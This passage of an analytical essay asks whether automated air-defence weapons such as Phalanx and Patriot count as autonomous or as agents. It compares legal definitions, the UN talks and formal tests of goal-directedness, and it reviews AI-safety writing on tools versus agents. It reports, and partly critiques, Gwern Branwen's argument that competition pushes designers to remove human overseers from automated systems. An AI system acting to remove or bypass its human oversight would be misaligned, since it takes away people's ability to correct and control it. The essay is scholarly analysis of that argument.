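British doctrine on drones used to require much more of an autonomous system. From 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would work out from its surroundings how to bring about a desired state, and could choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. A system that followed preset rules in response to its sensors was only "automated".

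The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 fell far short of this standard because its computer could register only the state of the launchers, not what the tactical director wanted.

The table below applies the three definitions to the weapons. The entries are inferences from the wording, not official rulings.

| Weapon and mode | US directive | Red Cross | Earlier UK definition |
|---|---|---|---|
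| Phalanx, automatic | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Automated |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Semi-autonomous in use, though the system also has an autonomous mode | Not autonomous, if the crew really chooses the target | Automated |
| Patriot, automatic | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Automated |

The British column is the same in every row because the mode affects who approves a shot, not what the computer understands. Of the three definitions, the British one is by far the closest to a test for agency, because it covers goals, alternatives and understanding, which are much of what people have in mind when they deny that interceptors are agents.

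The British definition of autonomous weapons was a weak basis for regulation, because a government could promise never to build such weapons and still field any number of guns like the Phalanx that hit the USS Missouri. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that it was out of step with other governments' definitions, and British policy later shifted its focus to whether the human involvement suits the context.

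### Operators with little to do

Patriot's semi-automatic mode counts as non-autonomous only if approving a recommendation amounts to choosing a target. Bode and Watts doubt that it always does. They argue that human control over air defences has often become nominal, with a person formally approving the decision but contributing little to it.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems from public sources and examined which tasks each system performs itself and which it leaves to its operators. Over several decades, computers took over more of the work of detecting, tracking and ranking targets, and operators increasingly became supervisors. Bode and Watts think operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation around them, and can question the system's output rather than simply trust it. The Patriot crew that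 shot down a British Tornado in 2003 failed to meet at least the second condition, because it was cut off from most outside information.

Bode and Watts also worry about precedent. Armed forces kept buying and using systems that gave humans a token role, and this may have shaped what people now regard as normal, even though no government ever announced that such a role was acceptable. A government negotiating rules for new weapons can then point to air defences as proof that a supervisor with a few seconds and a stop button is enough human control.

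The catalogue is good evidence that automation in air defence is widespread and not limited to one or two American weapons. But public sources give better information about what a system can do than about which mode its crews choose, and some of the information comes from the companies that sell the systems. A list of capabilities also cannot show how often operators reject a bad recommendation.

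Bode and Watts's evidence that human control is often nominal comes from accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns. Accidents are a biased sample because when an operator correctly refuses to fire at an airliner, there is usually no public inquiry, so nobody knows how many such refusals there are. "Often nominal" is a fair description of the cases they examine, but the evidence doesn't establish how common those cases are.

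In some accidents, the operators made errors that the automated system did not. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew had a large part in the decision to fire, and they would have done better to trust the altitude on their screens. Bode and Watts can reply that this supports their view, since frightened people who misread a display in a few minutes aren't exercising meaningful control either. That seems right, but it means the problem is partly the speed of the encounter, which giving operators more authority would not fix.

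### Control in advance

Defenders of these weapons answer that people control them mostly before the shooting starts, by deciding where to put them, what they may fire at, when to switch them on and how many rounds to load. Phalanx can't follow an aircraft over the horizon, and it soon runs out of ammunition. On this view, a crew's brief look at the screen matters less than it seems, because most of the control comes from these limits.

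The fact that people set the limits is a good answer to the claim that nobody controls the gun. It is much less convincing as an answer about any particular shot, because the limits may not fit the situation in which the weapon fires. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that the Tornado met them, and the limits on the Jarrett's gun did not account for the Missouri. In both cases, the weapon operated within the limits people had set and still did something nobody wanted.

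The same limits on a weapon give people less control over what it hits near a busy air base than on the open sea, because more harmless objects near the base fit its targeting criteria.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have argued about these definitions at the United Nations for more than a decade, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

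Small changes in a definition's wording can include or exclude whole classes of weapon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, one of the most debated questions at a 2025 session was whether to add "identify" to a draft about weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Each added function makes the class smaller, because a weapon would have to perform all of them without human help. By December, the word had been added to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the group of governmental experts that ran the talks, which covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

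Phalanx probably still qualifies, though this depends on what counts as identifying a target. The gun matches objects to criteria such as speed and heading, but it arguably doesn't determine what they are. If identification required that, the rules would exclude the weapons least able to tell objects apart.

Under the December draft, a weapon also counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if a human set the parameters for its targets, so Phalanx's operators can't exempt it by adjusting the speed limits for its targets. A weapon still counts as "lethal" if its operators use it only to destroy objects, so the definition can cover a gun that has only ever shot at missiles.

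In September 2026 the experts adopted a final report by consensus. Shortly beforehand, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair told them that its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its primary function or what its designers built it for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but did not adopt them.

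This differs sharply from the American exception, which depends on purpose. On the chair's reading, the definition does not treat Phalanx differently for being defensive. A Patriot battery would seem to count even when its crew approves every shot, because it still has an automatic mode. The chair did, however, make the same distinction as the US directive between personnel choosing a particular formation and the machine choosing targets within a class.

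The talks dealt with the argument about advance control mainly through limits on use. The December draft called on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. States were also to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use. This last rule is one of the few parts of the draft that address something like a richer kind of agency. Existing interceptors would easily satisfy it if, as seems likely, they can't rewrite their own criteria.

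There is still disagreement over how strict the adopted version is. In August the ICRC (2026) had welcomed a requirement that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped those terms and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that human judgement and control did not mean constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, which is very close to the case for automatic interceptors, a weapon could still act autonomously, for example to protect itself, within parameters a human had authorised.

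The convention's review conference then met in Geneva in November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. It gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). It did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports.

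Accounts of the conference mention no new definition, so the September wording appears to be the latest that governments have agreed on. It isn't final, since the chair called it a "working characterization" and Turkey noted that it leaves future understandings open. The December draft had mentioned possibly excluding certain types of system, and governments that own interceptors might well ask for such an exclusion.

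### Autonomous without being an agent

A weapon can be autonomous under the American, Red Cross and UN definitions without being an agent in any richer sense. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, although a mine does not adjust its behaviour to reach a goal. Mines would also count as autonomous weapons under the US directive if it did not exclude them. A device as simple as a mine can meet the definition, so the fact that Phalanx meets it is no evidence that the gun plans, understands or wants anything.

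Conversely, a weapon could be a much better candidate for agency than Phalanx and still count as semi-autonomous under the US directive. A battery's software might compare strategies for the coming week, represent the risk that an enemy would destroy the battery, and work out new ways to protect a city, but need a human's approval before each shot. The directive would class this battery alongside an ordinary homing missile, as long as the human really selected each target and the software had no mode for firing without one.

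The legal definitions cover whether a weapon acts without an order, which may be enough for deciding who must supervise a gun. They leave out inner workings largely because lawyers are concerned with keeping people answerable for what weapons do. The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and that holds whether or not the machine is an agent. But predicting what a system might do outside the situations its designers expected requires knowing whether it can plan, and two weapons in the same legal class can differ completely in that.

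## Formal tests for agency applied to an interceptor

Knowing whether a weapon is pursuing a goal can help us predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Several groups of AI researchers have proposed ways to calculate whether a system is pursuing a goal. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

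Dennett called different methods of predicting a thing's behaviour "stances". Someone who takes the physical stance predicts behaviour from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, while someone who takes the design stance predicts it from how the thing is supposed to work. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given the beliefs and desires attributed to it.

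Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, adapt three of Dennett's examples. The intentional stance doesn't help explain a falling stone, because even if the stone "wants" to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can pick strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. So the intentional stance can be useful even for a system that doesn't plan.

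For Phalanx, the design stance and the intentional stance usually give the same predictions. If a missile swerves left, we can predict that the gun will swing left by assuming either that it follows its radar or that it is trying to save the ship. The predictions differ in unusual cases such as the Yugiri accident, when the radar locked on to the aircraft towing the target. Anyone who knew the gun's criteria could have predicted that. Someone taking the intentional stance would have to say that the gun "believed" the aircraft was a missile, and would need to know the design to guess which false beliefs it was prone to.

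People disagree about how strongly successful prediction supports calling a system an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's criterion, if describing a system as an agent is useful, that is at least good evidence that it is one. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) replies that predicting what a system does is different from finding the mechanism that causes it. Either way, the evidence that Phalanx is an agent is weak, because the design stance predicts the gun's behavior at least as well as describing it as an agent does.

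### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it tries to achieve. An observer then compares how well the two kinds of description explain what the system did:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour under all the agent descriptions together, and D is its probability under all the device descriptions together. The formula is for an observer who starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device.

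Within each group, shorter descriptions get more weight. This is a form of Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations. In the idealised version, a description L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while in the agent descriptions it headed for a balloon, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device descriptions by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the test favoured the agent descriptions by about 940 to one. The test also favoured the agent descriptions when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon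 was hard to reach by accident.

In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. The device descriptions fit this path better than any description of an agent with a single fixed goal, but much worse than descriptions of agents that could change goals. Phalanx also changes targets, moving to the next threat once it classifies the first as destroyed. An observer who considered only the hypothesis "it wants to hit the first missile" might wrongly conclude that the gun was a device.

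A toy gun with made-up numbers illustrates the method. The gun can point in eight directions, and it always points at the threat. A lookup table needs a 3-bit answer for each of the eight threat directions, or 24 bits in total. The table and the agent description, "point at the threat", both predict the gun perfectly, so only their lengths matter. If the agent description takes 10 bits, the method favors it by 2^(24 − 10) = 2^14, or 16,384 to one.

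Suppose the language for describing devices has a 5-bit instruction meaning "point where the radar points". The odds now favour the device description by 2^(10 − 5), or 32 to one. The probability that the gun is an agent falls from over 99.99 per cent to about 3 per cent, although the gun hasn't changed.

More observations wouldn't settle whether the interceptor is an agent. Orseau and colleagues point out that evidence soon outweighs an observer's starting bias, but this only happens when the competing descriptions make different predictions. Here they all predict the same behavior, so the result depends on the language used to write them. Engineers have good reason to include a short instruction for following a radar in that language, because motors that do this are ordinary parts. Nobody has a comparably short mechanical rule for AlphaGo's network, so the verdict that it is an agent depends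 much less on the choice of language.

Even without the short instruction, the agent description is shorter only if the observer has seen threats from enough different directions. The device description is a table that only has to be right about the directions the observer has seen. After threats from three directions, the table takes 9 bits, which is still less than the 10 bits for the goal. A fourth direction raises it to 12 bits, which makes the agent description shorter. If the observer had instead watched the gun deal with a hundred missiles from the same direction, the device description would still be shorter.

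Mistakes also take bits to encode. If a goal description allows for one wrong action in a hundred, each mistake takes at least log2(100), or about 6.6, bits. "It shoots down missiles" would need these extra bits whenever the gun picked out a friendly aircraft, but "it picks out approaching objects within certain speeds" would not.

Orseau and colleagues recognise a further problem with the idealised version. A device description can be any computer program, including one that takes a goal and works out how to achieve it. The length of that program therefore limits how far an agent description can outscore a device description. They suggest also penalising device descriptions for computing time, but this may make everything look like an agent. One remedy is to count the length of each goal twice. In the toy example without the short instruction, that would cut the agent's advantage from 16,384:1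 to 16:1, since 2^(24 − 20) = 16.

### Reversing the controls

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent trying to stop the water. The method also struggles when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a full list of what it does is already short.

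Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe does not meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate this with a mouse standing on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75, and slips the opposite way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

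pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice gets so bad that p falls to 0.25, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows this will choose left in order to slide right, so its policy depends on what its actions do.

The same model fits a gun:

threat position → command to the motor → barrel movement → hit or miss

The threat's position also affects the last step directly. Each step follows a rule, which Kenton and colleagues call a mechanism and draw as a separate point in the diagram. The gun's policy is the rule that produces the command, and the motor's wiring is the rule that turns the command into movement. To test whether the gun is an agent, an experimenter reverses the wiring and checks whether the policy changes.

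| Wiring | Missile is to the left: the finished gun's command | Barrel moves | Command from an agent that knew about the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Left | Left | Left |
| Reversed | Left | Right | Right |

The finished gun presumably fails this test. Reversing the wiring turns its negative feedback into positive feedback. If the gun normally removes half the error at each correction, an error of 1 degree shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. With the wires reversed, it grows to 1.5 and then 2.25. Phalanx's radar would show the bullets missing by more and more, but nothing in the public descriptions suggests that its computer could detect that left and right had been swapped.

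A finished thermostat fails for the same reason. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they say that when an AI system learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes once training ends. An interceptor that ran on a trained and then frozen neural network would probably fail, as one with hand-written rules does.

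Phalanx and its designers, taken together, pass the test, because engineers who knew that the motors turned the other way would have written the opposite commands. But a landmine taken together with its designers would also pass, as would a rock with the plumber who chose it to fit a pipe. Passing in this way shows that somebody made or chose the object for a reason. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues instead that a goal assigned by a designer is not the machine's own, and that agency in a strong sense also requires a system to anticipate the future through its own organisation.

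Counting the designers as part of the system also works only for changes they could have known about. If a technician crossed two wires on a ship tomorrow, the engineers who designed the gun decades ago would not respond. The crew might notice and repair the fault, in which case the gun and crew together would pass the test, as expected.

### Does correcting the aim change the policy?

Phalanx adapts to some changes in the effects of its actions, because it tracks its own bullets and corrects its aim. If the mount sits one degree too far to the right, a command to point at 40 degrees sends the bullets to 41. The radar measures the miss, and the computer then responds to the same threat with a command of 39 degrees.

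Whether this is a new policy depends on what the observer records, as with Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction. If the observer counts the measured misses as part of the policy's input, only the behaviour has changed.

Kenton and colleagues suggest making the distinction concrete with repeated trials, where a system can change its policy only between trials. If each burst of fire is a trial, Phalanx adapts from one trial to the next and seems to pass. If each engagement is a trial, it passes only if the correction carries over to the next engagement, and the public sources don't report whether it does.

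The tests also check whether a system adapts because of what its actions achieve. The experimenter cuts the link between the actions and their effects, and an agent should then stop adapting. Suppose the barrel jams while the computer keeps sending commands. The size of the miss now depends on where the barrel jammed, and the computer would presumably keep adjusting its correction to match, even though no correction could help. (A fault monitor might stop the gun first.) If the computer does keep adjusting, the gun fails this test even when each burst counts as a trial.

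Cutting a different link can show what a system's goal is. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it wanted the cheese and not the position. Phalanx would still correct its aim if it were loaded with bullets too light to harm a missile. So if the gun has a goal at all, that goal is to keep the gap between bullets and missile small on the radar, not to protect the ship.

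*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) treats adaptation as a matter of degree. Building on the definition from Kenton and colleagues, it requires an agent to act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. It rates a thermostat's adaptation as "none". A self-driving car adapts to its circumstances without changing its underlying rule, while an advanced robotic gripper updates its rule after successes and failures. For example, the gripper can partly compensate if one finger becomes less responsive.

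By this standard Phalanx ranks well above the thermostat. It resembles the car if its correction lasts for only one engagement, but is closer to the gripper if the correction persists. Phalanx probably also represents how its actions lead to outcomes, since it has to predict where its bullets will meet the missile. Miehling and colleagues would then have to grant it a modest degree of what they call functional agency, even though it can't cope with reversed wires.

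*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement. In their scheme, a Class I system reacts without memory. A Class II system has memory but turns input I into output R by a fixed rule T, so R = T[I] plus noise. A Class III system changes T through its own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

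Phalanx is in at least Class II because of its tracks. It reaches Class III only if we count the stored aim correction as part of the rule and not just as part of the gun's memory, which is the same choice as before. Kagan and colleagues seem to have trouble with such choices too, since they list on/off thermostats as an example of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, as Class II.

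### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give each system a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options:

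MEG = the highest average of [log(probability the goal model gives the chosen action) − log(1/n)]

The goal model describes a system that pursues the goal with a certain level of skill and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. "Highest" means the observer picks the skill level that best predicts the system's behavior, so a clumsy system can still score above zero.

In one example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the best goal model scores an average of −0.50 and random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

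The toy gun with eight directions can score up to log 8, or 2.08. If it points at the threat 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the remaining directions at random, it scores 1.19, still higher than a perfect mouse, partly because the gun has more wrong directions to choose from. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. A choice between eight options can provide more of that evidence than a choice between two, so a high score should not be read as a high degree of agency.

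An easy task provides less evidence. Suppose the toy gun's shells burst so widely that firing in any of four directions would destroy the missile. A gun that always points straight at the missile now scores 0.69 for the goal of destroying the missile, because that goal no longer predicts which of the four directions the gun will point. It still scores 2.08 for the narrower goal of pointing straight at the missile. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind. As they enlarged the target area, the score for reaching it fell, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high.

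A system can also score highly by doing the opposite of what its designers wanted. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, and so does a gun that can only turn left or right and always turns the wrong way because its wires are reversed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems negative scores. But as the reversed gun shows, their measure differs from the test used by Kenton and colleagues in that it can give a perfect score to a policy that will never adapt.

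MEG also leaves Scheffler's problem of many goals unsolved, because it cannot show whether Phalanx is trying to protect the ship or only to close the gap between bullets and missile on the radar. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high. Phalanx affects the ship's survival mainly by sending bullets close to missiles, so a high score for saving the ship would imply a score at least about as high for closing the gap.

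The choice of what to measure can make the score meaningless. Anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it already does. A gun stuck at 40 degrees, for example, gets the maximum score for the goal of pointing at 40 degrees. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals about the world rather than about the system's own actions. They warn that a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong thing.

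MEG depends only on the policy, so we can't use it to determine whether Phalanx plans. A gun that looks up stored responses gets the same score as one that compares possible futures, if they act alike.

### The frame of reference

Every test so far has depended on a choice by the observer, such as the language for describing devices or the length of a trial. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency, largely from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a "reference frame" that the observer chooses.

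Their example is a thermostat, but the argument is easy to apply to Phalanx.

| Condition | A choice on which Phalanx meets it | A choice on which it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary separating it from its surroundings | Draw the boundary around the mount | Treat the mount as one part of the ship's defences |
| It is the source of its own actions | Begin with the computer's command to fire | Begin with the sailor who selected automatic mode |
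| It has a goal | Count closing the gap on the radar | Count only goals that a system sets for itself |
| It adapts | Count any change of aim | Count only changes to the rule for aiming |

The third condition is the most troublesome, because an observer can describe anything with outputs as if it had a goal. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which an observer could describe as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees. They also note that any behaviour is consistent with indifference to every outcome, since an indifferent system has no reason to prefer one action to another. An observer needs a further principle to exclude such empty goals.

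Some definitions of an agent make the choice of frame explicit. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from a history of actions and observations to its next action. Phalanx meets this definition, but if we swap inputs and outputs, its surroundings become the agent and the gun becomes their environment. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) requires more, including that an agent persists as an object and can affect things outside itself. Whether something persists depends partly on a chosen maintenance policy, which fits Phalanx because it lasts only if sailors maintain it.

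Like speed, agency can depend on a frame of reference without being only a matter of opinion. Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of the perspective and not of the system. But two people who agree on a frame can measure a ship's speed and get the same answer. Likewise, two people who agree on which inputs belong to Phalanx's policy can find out whether correcting its aim changes that policy.

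The comparison with speed is limited because there are no rules for converting agency from one frame to another, as there are for speed in physics. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they neither define a frame precisely nor formally prove their claim. Drawing the boundary is also an unsolved problem. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes a mathematical way of picking out the things that could act, but does not define the pursuit of goals.

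Agency depends on a frame, but some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour, a criterion close to Dennett's. Saying that the broken thermostat wants 20 degrees predicts nothing more than saying that it is stuck. Treating Phalanx as closing a gap on its radar does better, because it predicts that the gun will compensate for a crooked mount, but a description of the feedback loop predicts this too.

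### Testing a real gun

Nobody seems to have published an account of running one of these tests on a real interceptor. Most published examples are simple, such as grid worlds and thermostats, and recent work has turned to language models. For instance, Chiappetta and Mahari's *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems on five signs of intention, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects similar scales.

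*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the demanding conditions under which experiments can, in principle, reveal a system's goal. The experimenter must be able to observe everything relevant and design the situations in which the system acts. The system must pursue its goal perfectly and behave consistently in new situations. No real gun is perfect, so a test on Phalanx would at best show which goals fit its behaviour well. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that tests can show even this, because existing methods assume that researchers can list the possible goals in advance. This problem is less serious for a gun than for a language model, because a gun has few plausible goals.

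To apply the method of Orseau and colleagues, researchers would need a record of what the radar detected and what commands the computer sent. The record would have to include threats from many directions and harmless objects such as friendly aircraft and chaff. Film of a gun shooting down missiles wouldn't be enough. Researchers should also choose the languages for describing agents and devices before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick languages that gave the answer they wanted.

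The test used by Kenton and colleagues requires an experiment. The safest way to run it would be to connect the gun's actual software to a simulator. The experimenters would first run the software through normal engagements, then shift the simulated mount by a degree, reverse the motor's wiring or jam the barrel, and run enough engagements for the software to detect the change. They would record whether its commands changed and whether any such change lasted into the next engagement. The same simulator could supply the data for MEG, which requires trying other policies in the same environment.

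A simulator could also provide evidence about planning. Suppose two missiles are approaching and the gun can no longer stop the nearer one, but could stop the other if it fired immediately. A gun that always shoots at the nearest missile would lose that chance. If the gun chose the second missile, it might have compared the outcomes, or an engineer might have written a rule for exactly this case, and only someone who could read the software would know which.

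The US Navy and the manufacturer could presumably do all this. Outsiders could build a simulated gun from public information, but they would have to invent the rules for ranking threats, which aren't public. Any planning would most likely be in those rules, so the test would reveal only what the outsiders had put in.

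## Checklists of agency from AI research

A formal test of Phalanx would need its unpublished software, but anyone with a fair description of a system can work through a checklist. The shortest checklist has one item and comes from a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, neglected the difference between tools and agents. A forum user reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

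Karnofsky's tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. A tool then shows a person the result, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well. An agent carries out A. Google Maps is a tool because it scores routes and displays the best one, which the driver may ignore. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it answered questions on the quiz show Jeopardy!, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers with their scores.

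### An agent at the turn of a switch

By this distinction, Patriot becomes an agent when a soldier switches it from semi-automatic to automatic mode, even though this changes only the last step, in which Patriot launches an interceptor instead of displaying a recommendation.

Karnofsky was describing ways of running a program, so a switch that creates an agent without changing any calculation doesn't refute his distinction. It would if "agent" named a sort of machine. He mentions an "agent mode", and his argument works only if the last step is easy to replace, because he hoped developers of very capable AI would replace it. The distinction depends on whether a person comes between the calculation and the launch. That matters a great deal to a pilot flying past, but it doesn't measure how well the computer plans.

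Read literally, Karnofsky's definition of an agent also requires more than switching to automatic mode, because the system must first search for the action that maximises something. If Patriot's computer only matches a track against rules for firing, it does no such search. In automatic mode it would then be neither a tool nor an agent by his definitions, and the same would be true of a landmine.

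Patriot in semi-automatic mode was also a poor tool by Karnofsky's standard, which requires a tool to show its reasoning and the alternatives. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. A display closer to what Karnofsky had in mind might have read, with invented numbers, "anti-radiation missile 55 per cent, descending aircraft 40 per cent, ten more seconds would help to tell". The crew would still have had to decide quickly, but they would have known that the identification was uncertain.

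Karnofsky also considered the objection that a tool has to collect data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool can take its data as fixed and ask a person before gathering more, apart from a few simple steps that its designers know to be safe. Patriot's radar shows how hard it can be to tell which steps are safe. It searches, locks on and sends identification challenges in both modes, without asking anyone. In 2003 an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar because it had locked on to him, although the battery had not launched anything.

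### Pressure to remove the human

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that most software, unlike Google Maps, acts without a person's approval. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a car changes its fuel mix the same way. We notice programs like Google Maps because they involve us in the decision. Designers leave people out where getting their advice would take too much time or effort, or where it would add too little.

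In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to human oversight. The law implies that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps come to take most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions while the overseer remains. As the program gets faster, the human accounts for a larger share of the delay, so the incentive to remove them grows. Branwen expects this pressure wherever people compete, including in war.

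His other argument is that acting makes a system better at working things out, because it can choose which data to collect. Phalanx, for example, measures its aiming error by firing and tracking the bullets, which it couldn't do by tracking the missile alone. But this doesn't require automatic mode, since the radar can measure the misses just as well after a sailor presses the button to fire.

Amdahl's law partly explains why automatic modes exist. In the earlier illustration, a Patriot battery had 30 seconds to launch, and removing the crew would let it launch after 10, three times as fast. A trading firm would pay a lot for that speedup, since each moment saved may earn money. An interceptor gains much less, because a launch at 30 seconds would still be in time. The pressure to automate becomes severe when several missiles arrive together or a single missile is seconds from a ship.

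The history only partly supports the argument. Time pressure pushed Patriot crews into automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, but the US Army reportedly gave up the mode after the shootdowns of 2003, even though the missiles it faces have not become slower.

Branwen writes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and that people will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. Patriot's automatic mode was considerably worse at leaving friendly aircraft alone. These exceptions make his claim hard to refute, since it is compatible with both adopting an automatic mode and abandoning it. It does suggest that armies will return to automatic modes once their computers classify aircraft more reliably, or once an enemy fires more missiles than a crew can approve. General Gainey's 2025 call for defences that pick an interceptor automatically is some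 evidence for this prediction.

Karnofsky accepted that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but thought the remedy was security measures to stop reckless people from launching one. That remedy is harder to apply to air defence, where the people under the most pressure to remove the human operator are those being attacked with missiles.

### Agency by degrees

Later writers mostly gave up on dividing systems into two groups and proposed lists of features that a system can have to different degrees. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, listed six:

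- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones
- consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale: its choices are sensitive to effects at large distances and over long periods
- coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best
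- flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change

Phalanx seems to do well on coherence, as does a thermostat, because neither has parts that work toward conflicting goals. Coherence is impressive in a system that has many plans to choose from and could be divided between them. Phalanx may have no plans at all, so its coherence only reflects its simplicity. It rates close to zero on scale, because it deals only with events within a few miles and about the next minute.

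Alan Chan and colleagues (2023), who studied the harms that increasingly agent-like systems could cause, list four characteristics of agency: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between. Switching Patriot's mode changes its directness of impact but not the other three, so Karnofsky's distinction roughly corresponds to that one characteristic. Underspecification is low in both modes because engineers specified what counts as a threat and how to respond.

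Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) rate systems on goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) summarises this as how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. The sky over Kuwait in 2003 was a far more complex environment than open sea, but Patriot performed poorly there. Because the standard is what a system can achieve, Patriot rates lower on environmental complexity than its surroundings might suggest.

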